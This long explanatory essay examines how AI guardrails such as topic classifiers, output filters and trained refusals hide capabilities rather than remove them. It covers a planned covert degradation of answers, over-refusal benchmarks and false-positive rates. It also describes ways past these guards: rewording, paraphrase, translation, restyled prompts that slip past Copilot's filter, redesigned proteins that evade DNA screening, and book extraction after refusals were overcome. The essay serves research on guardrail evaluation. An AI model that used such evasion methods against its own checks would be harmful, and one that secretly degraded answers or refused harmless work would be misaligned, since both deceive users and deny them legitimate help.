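On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic stated that the two were the same underlying model, so outsiders did not have to infer what it could do, as they had in the earlier cases. Fable had an additional set of topic classifiers, while Mythos had the same safeguards lifted in some areas.

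Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Anthropic tested Fable on offensive cyber tasks with the fallback switched off, so that flagged requests got no answer. Fable made no progress on the tasks, yet Anthropic described Mythos as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Someone who saw only Fable's results might have concluded that the model knew nothing about hacking. Trained refusal can't explain the difference, because any refusals trained into the weights would be in both versions.

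Anthropic's testers did not try to evade the classifiers in that evaluation, but others did, by looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Participants in an outside bug bounty found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. These results help estimate how hard the capability is to reach. Anthropic was giving other customers access to the capability, so it was already known to exist.

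#### What the classifiers caught

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That average includes the many people who never asked about biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In the first weeks, a biology student could therefore have triggered a fallback with nearly every question, even if a programmer never saw one.

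A journalist who asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch was moved to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer.

Anthropic accepts some such cases deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

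#### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

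Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. Although the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, the comparison was the right one to make. A successful bypass proves that the filter has a gap, but measuring how much the gap exposed requires knowing what people could already get elsewhere.

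The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

#### Later versions

In the August update, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining which biology content the classifier should catch, retrained the classifier on new examples, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolbook biology now mostly reached Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company describes no change to Fable itself, so Fable apparently began answering these questions because the classifier no longer intercepted them, not because it had learned more biology.

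Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened, according to a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release. The post also reports Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards.

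The arrangement continued in version 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again calls Fable and Mythos the same underlying model and says the safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. It gives only a Mythos score on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, so that score is the best published measure of what Fable's weights can do in those fields.

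Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests for offensive cyber techniques go to Opus 4.8, while Opus 5 handles a large share of dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) and a few tasks in developing advanced AI models. The same article says that no model answers requests meant to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

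The classifiers also scan web pages, files and stored memories that enter the conversation, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. ChatGPT's name filter had the same weakness, but its users lost the conversation, whereas Fable users normally still get an answer, with a label naming the model that produced it.

### Missing rates and hidden guardrails

News reports are bad evidence of how often users get past a guardrail, because the prompts that work are the ones people share. 404 Media found Reddit users posting their successful Sora prompts as a kind of game. If each of those users had failed twenty times first, the posts would look the same. To estimate a rate, researchers need a fixed set of requests chosen before anyone knows the results, as in the experiments that replace a character's name with a description.

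Anthropic published figures, but they are narrower than they seem. The share of sessions with a fallback isn't the share of requests blocked, because a session can contain one question or a hundred. A relative improvement doesn't show how many errors remain. If the launch classifier blocked 900 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would still leave 135 blocked. None of these figures gives the share of harmful requests that got through.

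Guardrails can also be invisible. According to Understanding AI, page 13 of Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 stated that the system would subtly worsen its answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced AI models, and that users would not be able to see this. Researchers protested, partly because it would have spoiled their tests of the model. Anthropic dropped the plan within about a day of the launch and switched to a visible fallback.

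A user who is refused at least knows that something was withheld. Under the original plan, a researcher would have received a mediocre answer and might reasonably have thought it was the best the model could do. People learned of the measure because the company disclosed it. Otherwise, they would have had to compare the model with an unrestricted copy, which few outsiders have.

### When removal is not the aim

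Some of these measures are reasonable if the company was not trying to remove anything from the model. A filter has advantages over retraining, including speed. OpenAI could correct its mistake about David Mayer within days. Anthropic had a new cyber classifier ready less than three weeks after the government acted, and could loosen the biology classifier again in August. If unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of biology, reversing the damage would probably have required more training.

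Blocking can also save a company money or time. Techdirt suggests that blocking names may be the cheapest way for an AI company to avoid nuisance legal threats, though it thinks the practice is neither sustainable nor sensible. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, so it released the model with a broad one and narrowed it later. That choice mostly hurt biologists, but it let programmers use the model sooner.

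Blocking a label entirely can be the right response to a rare but serious error. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the gorilla incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that people seldom need software to find a gorilla, and that mislabelling another person would do real harm. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it is less convincing after eight years. The block also reduces the pressure to finish the repair.

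The strongest reason to keep a capability in a model is that some people should have access to it. Anthropic says that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Removing knowledge of pathogens and toxins from a model's weights would take it away from vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own experts' drug design work about tenfold. If the guardrail is outside the model, the company can lift the restriction for chosen customers. Anthropic now does this through separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

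A developer could instead train two models, one with the dangerous material and one without, and release only the second. That would protect the public version better, since a jailbreak could recover only what the model had learned or could work out. But the developer would have to pay for a second training run, and it would be hard to leave out the material that helps attackers without also leaving out much of what a medical student needs.

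Keeping one model behind a filter protects against misuse only as long as the classifier works and the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. The company, sometimes together with a government, also decides who counts as a legitimate user, and a hospital laboratory that fails the vetting can't use the capability even though the model still has it.

None of these advantages helps someone who asks for deletion. If OpenAI responded to Scorza's request by blocking his name, as Techdirt infers, whatever the model had learned about him stayed in its weights.

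## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

Experiments with a fixed set of requests can show how often indirect prompts get past a guardrail, which users' clips from Sora 2 could not. If researchers vary the words and the meaning of the requests separately, they can also find out which of the two the guardrail reacts to. The simplest version has four conditions, in which a trigger word, such as a listed name or "kill", is either present or absent and the request is either harmful or harmless.

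| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word present | How to kill someone | How to kill a computer process |
| Trigger word absent | How to end a neighbour's life | How to bake bread |

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) contrasts the two "kill" questions, and the bottom row adds the other two cases. A guardrail that responds to meaning does well in all four cells. A filter that only looks for "kill" misses the threat to the neighbour and blocks the programmer. A filter that blocks everything or nothing also gets two cells right, so a test that covers only one column can make a useless filter look perfect.

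These experiments show what a guardrail reacts to, but they don't show whether a developer removed anything. If the forbidden output appears when the trigger word is absent, however, the model can evidently produce it.

### Characters without their names

The best-known test of this kind is by He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*. They tried to get image generators to draw 50 popular characters, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, with and without using the characters' names. Most of their figures come from Playground v2.5, an open model, which they ran without a company's filters.

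They used two scores:

$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C) \qquad\qquad \text{CONS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{C} c(C)$$

For each character $C$, $d(C)$ is 1 if GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, recognises the character in the generated picture, and 0 otherwise. $c(C)$ is the probability that another model answers yes when asked whether the picture shows the character's general traits, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse. DETECT counts recognisable characters, and CONS measures whether users still get roughly what they wanted. A generator that returned random noise would have a perfect DETECT score of 0 but a very low CONS score.

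Playground produced about 60% of the characters when the prompts named them, and still produced about 48% when the prompts used 60-word descriptions without the names. Descriptions that long supply part of the resemblance, as with the *American Dad* clip. But the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, even though it doesn't mention a moustache, a red cap or blue overalls.

Such short prompts work because developers train image models on captioned pictures, adjusting the model's weights until the words in a caption help predict the picture. If "plumber" and "videogame" appear together mostly in captions about Mario, the pair comes to predict Mario much as his name does. He and colleagues tested this by counting how often candidate words appeared with each character's name in several large datasets. Words chosen from LAION-2B, a dataset of image captions, usually worked better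 than those from text-only datasets. Five of them nearly matched the 60-word descriptions, and twenty did better. Blocklists handle this poorly because blocking "plumber" would also stop people from getting pictures of plumbers.

The model was also sensitive to spelling. When the researchers randomly replaced three letters in each name, the number of characters detected fell from 33 to 1, although the model's weights had not changed. Someone who tried only the garbled names might have concluded that Playground had never learned the characters.

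### Rewriting prompts and steering pictures

He and colleagues then tried to stop the characters from appearing without changing the model. First, they had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt, using instructions that approximate those OpenAI used for DALL·E 3. This cut the average number of characters detected from about 30 to 14. Rewriting can fail because a faithful description keeps the details that identify the character. The rewritten prompt for Mario still included the bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls. Failed rewrites contained more of the character's top five caption words than successful ones, on average 0.67 compared with 0.39.

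The other measure was a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should not contain. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, give the formula for one step:

$$\mathcal{E} = \omega\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(z_t, P_+) + (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(z_t, P_-)$$

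$\mathcal{E}_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise to remove from the unfinished picture $z_t$, given either the ordinary prompt $P_+$ or the negative prompt $P_-$. With $\omega$ at 7.5, the value used in the experiment, the second term, which is the estimate for the negative prompt, has a weight of −6.5. This pushes the picture away from what the model would draw in response to the negative prompt.

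The table gives He and colleagues' averages for Playground. The negative prompt here contained the character's name and up to ten associated keywords.

| Prompt | Characters detected, no negative prompt | Characters detected, with negative prompt | CONS, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 20.7 | 0.75 and 0.72 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 0.80 and 0.81 |

The combination worked about as well on three other open image models, but a video generator still produced 11 characters, down from 28. A negative prompt that said only "copyrighted character" made no difference. The operator therefore has to work out which character the user has in mind, which was assumed to be known in the main experiments.

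Negative prompting also relies on the capability it hides. To steer away from Mario, the software needs the model's estimate of how to draw him. If a developer had removed Mario from the weights, adding his name to the negative prompt would do little.

The automatic judge, GPT-4V, agreed with the majority of six human annotators, all of them authors of the paper, on 82.5% of a sample of 200 images. If it wrongly flagged 17.5% of the images in a set without any characters, it would report about nine in every 50. The lowest counts are well below nine, so many of its errors were probably missed characters, and the true counts may be somewhat higher. These errors make a difference between four and five meaningless, but they can't plausibly explain a fall from 30 to 4.

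Sarna and colleagues avoided the problem by having people judge the pictures. They used the same 50 characters and added instructions to make the design original. On Stable Diffusion 2, this reduced recognisable copies by 85% even though the prompt still named the character. On Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, the reduction was only about 8% to 10%. The researchers suggest that larger models may have memorised more. Adding rewriting and negative prompts brought the reduction to 98%, though a few characters were still recognisable on those two models.

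### Commercial image generators in 2026

Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 image models in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (March 2026). Eleven were commercial services from companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, with their guardrails in place. The 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. On average, about 50% of the prompts that named the target produced a recognisable version of it, compared with 27% to 28% of the prompts that only described it.

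The three open models refused none of the prompts. Among the commercial services, Stability AI's refused about 1% of prompts and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half. The three strictest services, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts with names, and most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. They refused prompts without names only a fifth to half as often, as one would expect if they relied heavily on a list of names. Hoag and colleagues think these services probably check finished images as well, but the error messages mentioned only content moderation, so outsiders couldn't tell which check had blocked a request.

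These rates probably understate what the models can draw. A refused prompt counts as producing nothing, even if the model made the picture and a filter then blocked it. Some of the descriptions, which a small language model wrote, were also inaccurate or too general. One gave Wonder Woman golden hair. Another described the actor Daniel Craig as tall and lean with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would fit many other actors.

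Celebrities appeared least often of any category. Hoag and colleagues suggest that vague descriptions could be the reason, but so could developers' removal of celebrities from the training data, or unlearning. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last two would mean the model lacks the faces. Measuring the effect of the guardrails would require switching them on and off, as Anthropic could do with Fable and Mythos.

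The detector was again imperfect, with 67.7% accuracy on a separate set of 14,809 images and a tendency to report protected material where there was none. The gap between named and described prompts is more reliable than either rate, because the same detector produced both.

Guardrails for characters can also block too much. *InGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark that forbids five characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob, and adds harmless prompts for other characters and look-alikes. A filter that blocks every blonde woman in a blue dress would catch Elsa but also wrongly block her look-alikes.

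### Harmless requests with alarming words

Researchers have studied over-blocking longer in text than in images. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 safe prompts, many with words that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench (Cui et al.) is a later benchmark for the same problem. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports that both benchmarks showed that chatbots with safety training often refused harmless prompts because of sensitive words.

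Guard models, the classifiers that check text going into or out of a chatbot, now do fairly well on XSTest. Chen lists a false-positive rate of 7.2% for one called WildGuard, which flagged 18 of the 250 safe prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 4.8% for a newer guard. But XSTest has been public for years, so developers have had plenty of time to prepare for it.

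Chen's own test used less familiar material, questions about Chinese law and regulation. One was whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. Laya, a small decision model, flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions (35.71%), and CLM-8B, a larger one, flagged 215 (90.34%). Chen had not yet trained either model on such questions, so these rates may not be typical of commercial guards.

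A high false-positive rate may also reflect general caution rather than sensitivity to particular words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) handles this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless inputs without trigger words from the rate on harmless inputs with them:

$$\Delta = RR_{\text{trigger}} - RR_{\text{baseline}}$$

Chen's results allow a rough version of this subtraction. On a general Chinese safety benchmark, Laya flagged 24.68% of harmless questions, about 11 percentage points less than its rate on the legal questions. CLM-8B flagged 92.82% of the general questions, slightly more than its 90% on the legal ones. Because it flagged nearly everything, its rate on the legal questions is weak evidence about the effect of alarming words. The two sets of questions differ in more than vocabulary, so editing the questions directly is a better test. When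 Chen inserted criminal-law terms into neutral questions, the untrained model's false alarms rose by 84.2%.

After Laya was trained on other questions from the same collection, it flagged only one of the 238. But its accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, and recovered only when Chen mixed general questions into the training, which raised it to 65.1%. A guard can evidently learn to tell a legal question from a threat, but it may get worse at other subjects in the process.

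#### More trigger words, more errors

Another approach keeps every request harmless and varies the number of suspicious words. The NotInject test set does this with words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.65%, but these increases amount to only four and three prompts, respectively.

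Google's ShieldGemma made no errors on NotInject. It also stopped only about a fifth of known jailbreak prompts in the tests by Ball and colleagues, so it may simply block few prompts of any kind.

Defences that developers train into the model itself can have the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two of them on 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override". StruQ refused 70% to 71% of the texts, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign refused 3.3% to 6.7% of general texts but 45% to 65% of texts about security, even though its training had included harmless security documents to prevent such errors. It had apparently still learned to react to a surface pattern, though a narrower one, in which a suspicious word appears in a security context.

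Some of a guard's apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that flagged harmless uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", but a notable share of its false positives were prompts that arguably deserved a flag.

#### How a guard learns the wrong lesson

Islam and Surdeanu measure how one-sided a word's use is in a guard's training data. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

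$$\delta = \frac{|c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}} + c_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two $c$ values count the word's appearances in safe and unsafe contexts. If "kill" appears 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, the score is 0.8. A classifier can then get most of its examples of "kill" right by learning the word and ignoring the sentence. This is much the same process that leads an image model to draw Mario when it gets the word "plumber".

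During training, the guard uses the score to give extra weight to mistakes where a word such as "kill" has its usual meaning. When "kill" means ending a computer process, the extra weight drops to zero. The guard also marks the words that led to each verdict, so a reviewer can see whether "kill" was responsible.

### Translation and paraphrase

A good translation changes almost every word and keeps the meaning. Earlier studies found that chatbots refused harmful requests less reliably outside English, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and found a less uniform pattern. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English. Grok models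 gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

Those 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models, since they include all 16 Grok configurations and many configurations differ only in how much randomness the software allows. The researchers found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of responses, so failure to understand the question explains little of why Grok seemed safer in some languages. The study tested only the models' own refusals, and separate guard classifiers may have different weaknesses.

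Zhang and colleagues use a formula from educational testing to separate the possible causes:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta$ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta$, the language's general difficulty is $\gamma$, and the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language is $\tau$. The factor $\alpha$ reflects how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but severe mistranslations caused some of the extreme values. If a translation changes the meaning, the comparison no longer tests wording.

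Paraphrasing within one language is a cleaner test. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied it to six guard models that judge a chatbot's answers. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 out of 1 for safety, but scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which counts as unsafe, although both are refusals.

Across the six guards, between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Of the answers it had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. An answer is counted if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so these figures are higher than the chance that any one paraphrase does. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of answers would be counted. The test reworded only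 answers, so it doesn't show how the guards would handle reworded requests.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. The average rate of changed verdicts, which had ranged from 28% to 51% across the guards, fell to between 7% and 25%, and most guards became slightly more accurate on a separate safety benchmark. A simpler version of the training reduced changes further, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe". Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, because a guard that rated every answer safe would never change its verdict.

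The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37% for answers confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10% for those confidently rated safe.

### Reworded proteins

DNA screening has a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, and most of their software looks for similarity to known ones. AI protein design tools can change a protein's sequence while roughly keeping its shape, and so perhaps its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software would still recognise such variants. According to heise online's *Study*, they generated more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four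 screening systems.

The existing tools could not reliably detect the variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated more likely to keep their function. So a system that matches sequences can improve a lot without identifying what a protein does.

The 97% depends on predictions of which variants would work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later laboratory study with harmless proteins that was somewhat reassuring. The study suggested that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and differs enough to escape the updated screening software. In the paper's own, harder test, two of the four updated screening tools performed well without further changes. Of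 the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

False alarms are also a known problem in nucleic acid screening. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a standard tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a pathogen or toxin sequence of concern.

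Wittmann and colleagues expect matching to become less effective as design tools improve, and they want software that predicts a sequence's function directly. No such software is ready for routine use. The updates have made dangerous DNA harder to order, but the design tools are unchanged and can still produce the reworded sequences.

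## Extraction studies: memorized text behind refusals and output filters

Copied text is easier to check than a drawing's resemblance to Mario, which people can dispute. If a model writes 300 consecutive words of a novel, anyone with the book can compare the two, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the match. Researchers have used such comparisons to measure how much memorized text remains in models that normally refuse to recite it.

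### Testing one passage

Tokens are the words and word-pieces that a language model reads and writes. In the usual test, a tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and gives the model the first 50 (the prefix). Extraction succeeds if the model continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix), which come to about 38 words. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer and the result is either yes or no.

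A negative result can be misleading. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that Pythia 12B, an open model, failed to complete under this rule. The model got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the software picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. But chatbots usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, and with that method the model had a 16.2% chance of writing the whole suffix correctly.

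Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of the suffix:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is token number $t$ of the passage. The tester doesn't have to generate thousands of answers to estimate $p_z$. Running the true passage through the model once gives the probability of every token after the ones before it, and the tester multiplies the last 50. To get the suffix at least once with probability $p$, a user needs $n$ attempts, where

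$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If $p_z$ is 16.2%, a user would need about six attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of success. If it is 0.1%, a 95% chance would take nearly 3,000 attempts.

Even 0.1% is a high probability for 50 tokens in a row. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 50%, it would produce the whole suffix about once in a quadrillion attempts. Reaching 0.1% requires an average of about 87% per token, which almost never happens unless the model has memorized the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use 0.1% as their cut-off and count anything below it as zero. They note that this is a scientific threshold, and that text which takes a thousand attempts to extract may pose little practical risk.

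### Measuring a whole book

Exact matching is too strict for long outputs, because a model that reproduces most of a book will usually still drop or change a word somewhere. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. Their software finds runs of words that the output shares with the book, in the same order. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

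$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words in the passages that survive and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. Words in the gaps don't count, and neither do passages that appear in the wrong order, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, use a much lower threshold. They measure book memorization coverage (bmc@k), the percentage of a book's words that fall within a run of at least $k$ words that the model reproduced. They pool the matches from many answers to many prompts. Because the prompts describe the plot and may quote the book by accident, they also remove any run of five or more words that was already in the prompt.

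Suppose Ilse Varnholt's whole novel is this 20-word sentence: "The rain had stopped before dawn and the harbour smelled of tar, old rope and the coffee Marta had burned." The prompt asks for a scene in which Marta notices that the rain had stopped before dawn, and $k$ is 5.

| The model's answer | Words in the matching run | Words that count |
|---|---|---|
| The rain had stopped before dawn and the harbour smelled of fish. | 11 | 5, because the first six were in the prompt |
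| He brought tar, old rope and the coffee from the ship. | 6 | 6 |
| Marta had burned the letters. | 3 | 0, because the run is too short |

The answers cover 11 of the 20 words, so bmc@5 is 55%. Without the correction for the prompt, it would be 85%. Nv-recall would be zero because no run comes near 100 words.

Pooling answers also makes the matches look more continuous than they are in any single answer. The 11 words form one unbroken block in the book, but they came from two answers. Liu and colleagues report that one model covered a block of 3,761 words from *The Hunger Games*, but its longest run in a single answer was 467 words. The single-answer figure is the better guide to what a user would see.

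### Filters that block exact copies

An output filter that compares strings seems well suited to blocking memorized text, since the developer knows exactly what to look for. By 2022, GitHub's code-completion assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with public code. GitHub had not published the details, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter, MemFree, to study the idea in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense*.

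MemFree works while the model is writing. The developer first indexes ten-token sequences from the training data. Before adding each token to the answer, the software checks whether that token would complete an indexed sequence. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks another. The model therefore cannot write an indexed sequence, and an answer that is mostly new loses only the copied parts.

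The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes flags a sequence it doesn't contain but never misses one it does. An index of every ten-token sequence in 800 gigabytes of training text took up 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only repeated sequences, which models are more likely to memorize, reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes, but the filter is then guaranteed to catch only those sequences.

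#### Why near-copies get through

MemFree changes individual word choices without changing the model's weights. If the next word of a memorized licence is "and", but that word would complete a forbidden sequence, the most likely alternative may be "&". The preceding text is then almost the same as before, so the next words of the licence are still the most likely continuation. A change about once every ten tokens can be enough to satisfy the filter, and a reader would hardly notice it.

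Ippolito and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data is public. MemFree made the outputs much less similar to the originals on average, especially where the training data contained many copies of a passage. But some answers were still near-copies, many of them lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases the filtered answer was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered one.

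Exact matching also makes memorization look rarer. With no filter, counting close matches as well as exact ones as much as doubled the share of passages the models appeared to have memorized. Ippolito and colleagues used an overlap score from machine translation to identify close matches, and they acknowledge that their cut-off may produce both false positives and false negatives.

Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. The researchers asked Copilot to complete a famous function from the computer game *Quake*. The filter blocked the answer when they gave it the original opening. When they changed the opening's layout or naming convention, Copilot applied the same change throughout and wrote the rest of the function. The output was recognisably the same function, but it no longer matched the original closely enough to be blocked. In other cases, Copilot's output passed the filter without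 any such change to the prompt because it contained a small error, an unusual capital or different spacing.

More capable models make this problem worse because they are better at applying a change of style throughout a memorized passage. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which can recognise reworded text, but they warn that no one can list every possible change of style in advance.

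#### What companies use now

Output filters are now used alongside prompt filters, trained refusal and system prompts, as Liu and colleagues note. Google's Gemini has an output check for what the company calls recitation. When the check detects recitation, the user's software receives an empty response with a notice. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the notice included the book's title and start and end positions, so the check could identify particular works. It is unclear how heavily a passage can be reworded and still trigger the check.

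Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that run Gemini. The check needs some record to compare against, but MemFree's index shows that the record doesn't have to be a readable copy.

### Open models without safeguards

Testing models without refusals and filters helps show what those guardrails hold back. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models that continue text instead of answering like a chatbot. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have trained on. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 passages.

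Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part, but the exceptions were extreme. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. An average over all 200 books or a test of a few random passages would obscure this.

The passage test gives the model a lot of help, because every prompt contains 50 tokens of the book that someone without a copy couldn't supply. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama only the first few words of the first chapter and had it continue from its own output. Llama produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book, which so short a prompt could not have supplied, and the procedure gives the same result every time.

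This experiment required control over how the software searches for likely sequences, which a chatbot's customers don't have. Its results also don't apply directly to closed models, whose developers may have used different data or taken steps against memorization.

### Four commercial systems

Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough, they kept asking for more until the system refused, reached the end or used up the budget. They supplied no other text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request, but the researchers first had to overcome refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

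The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

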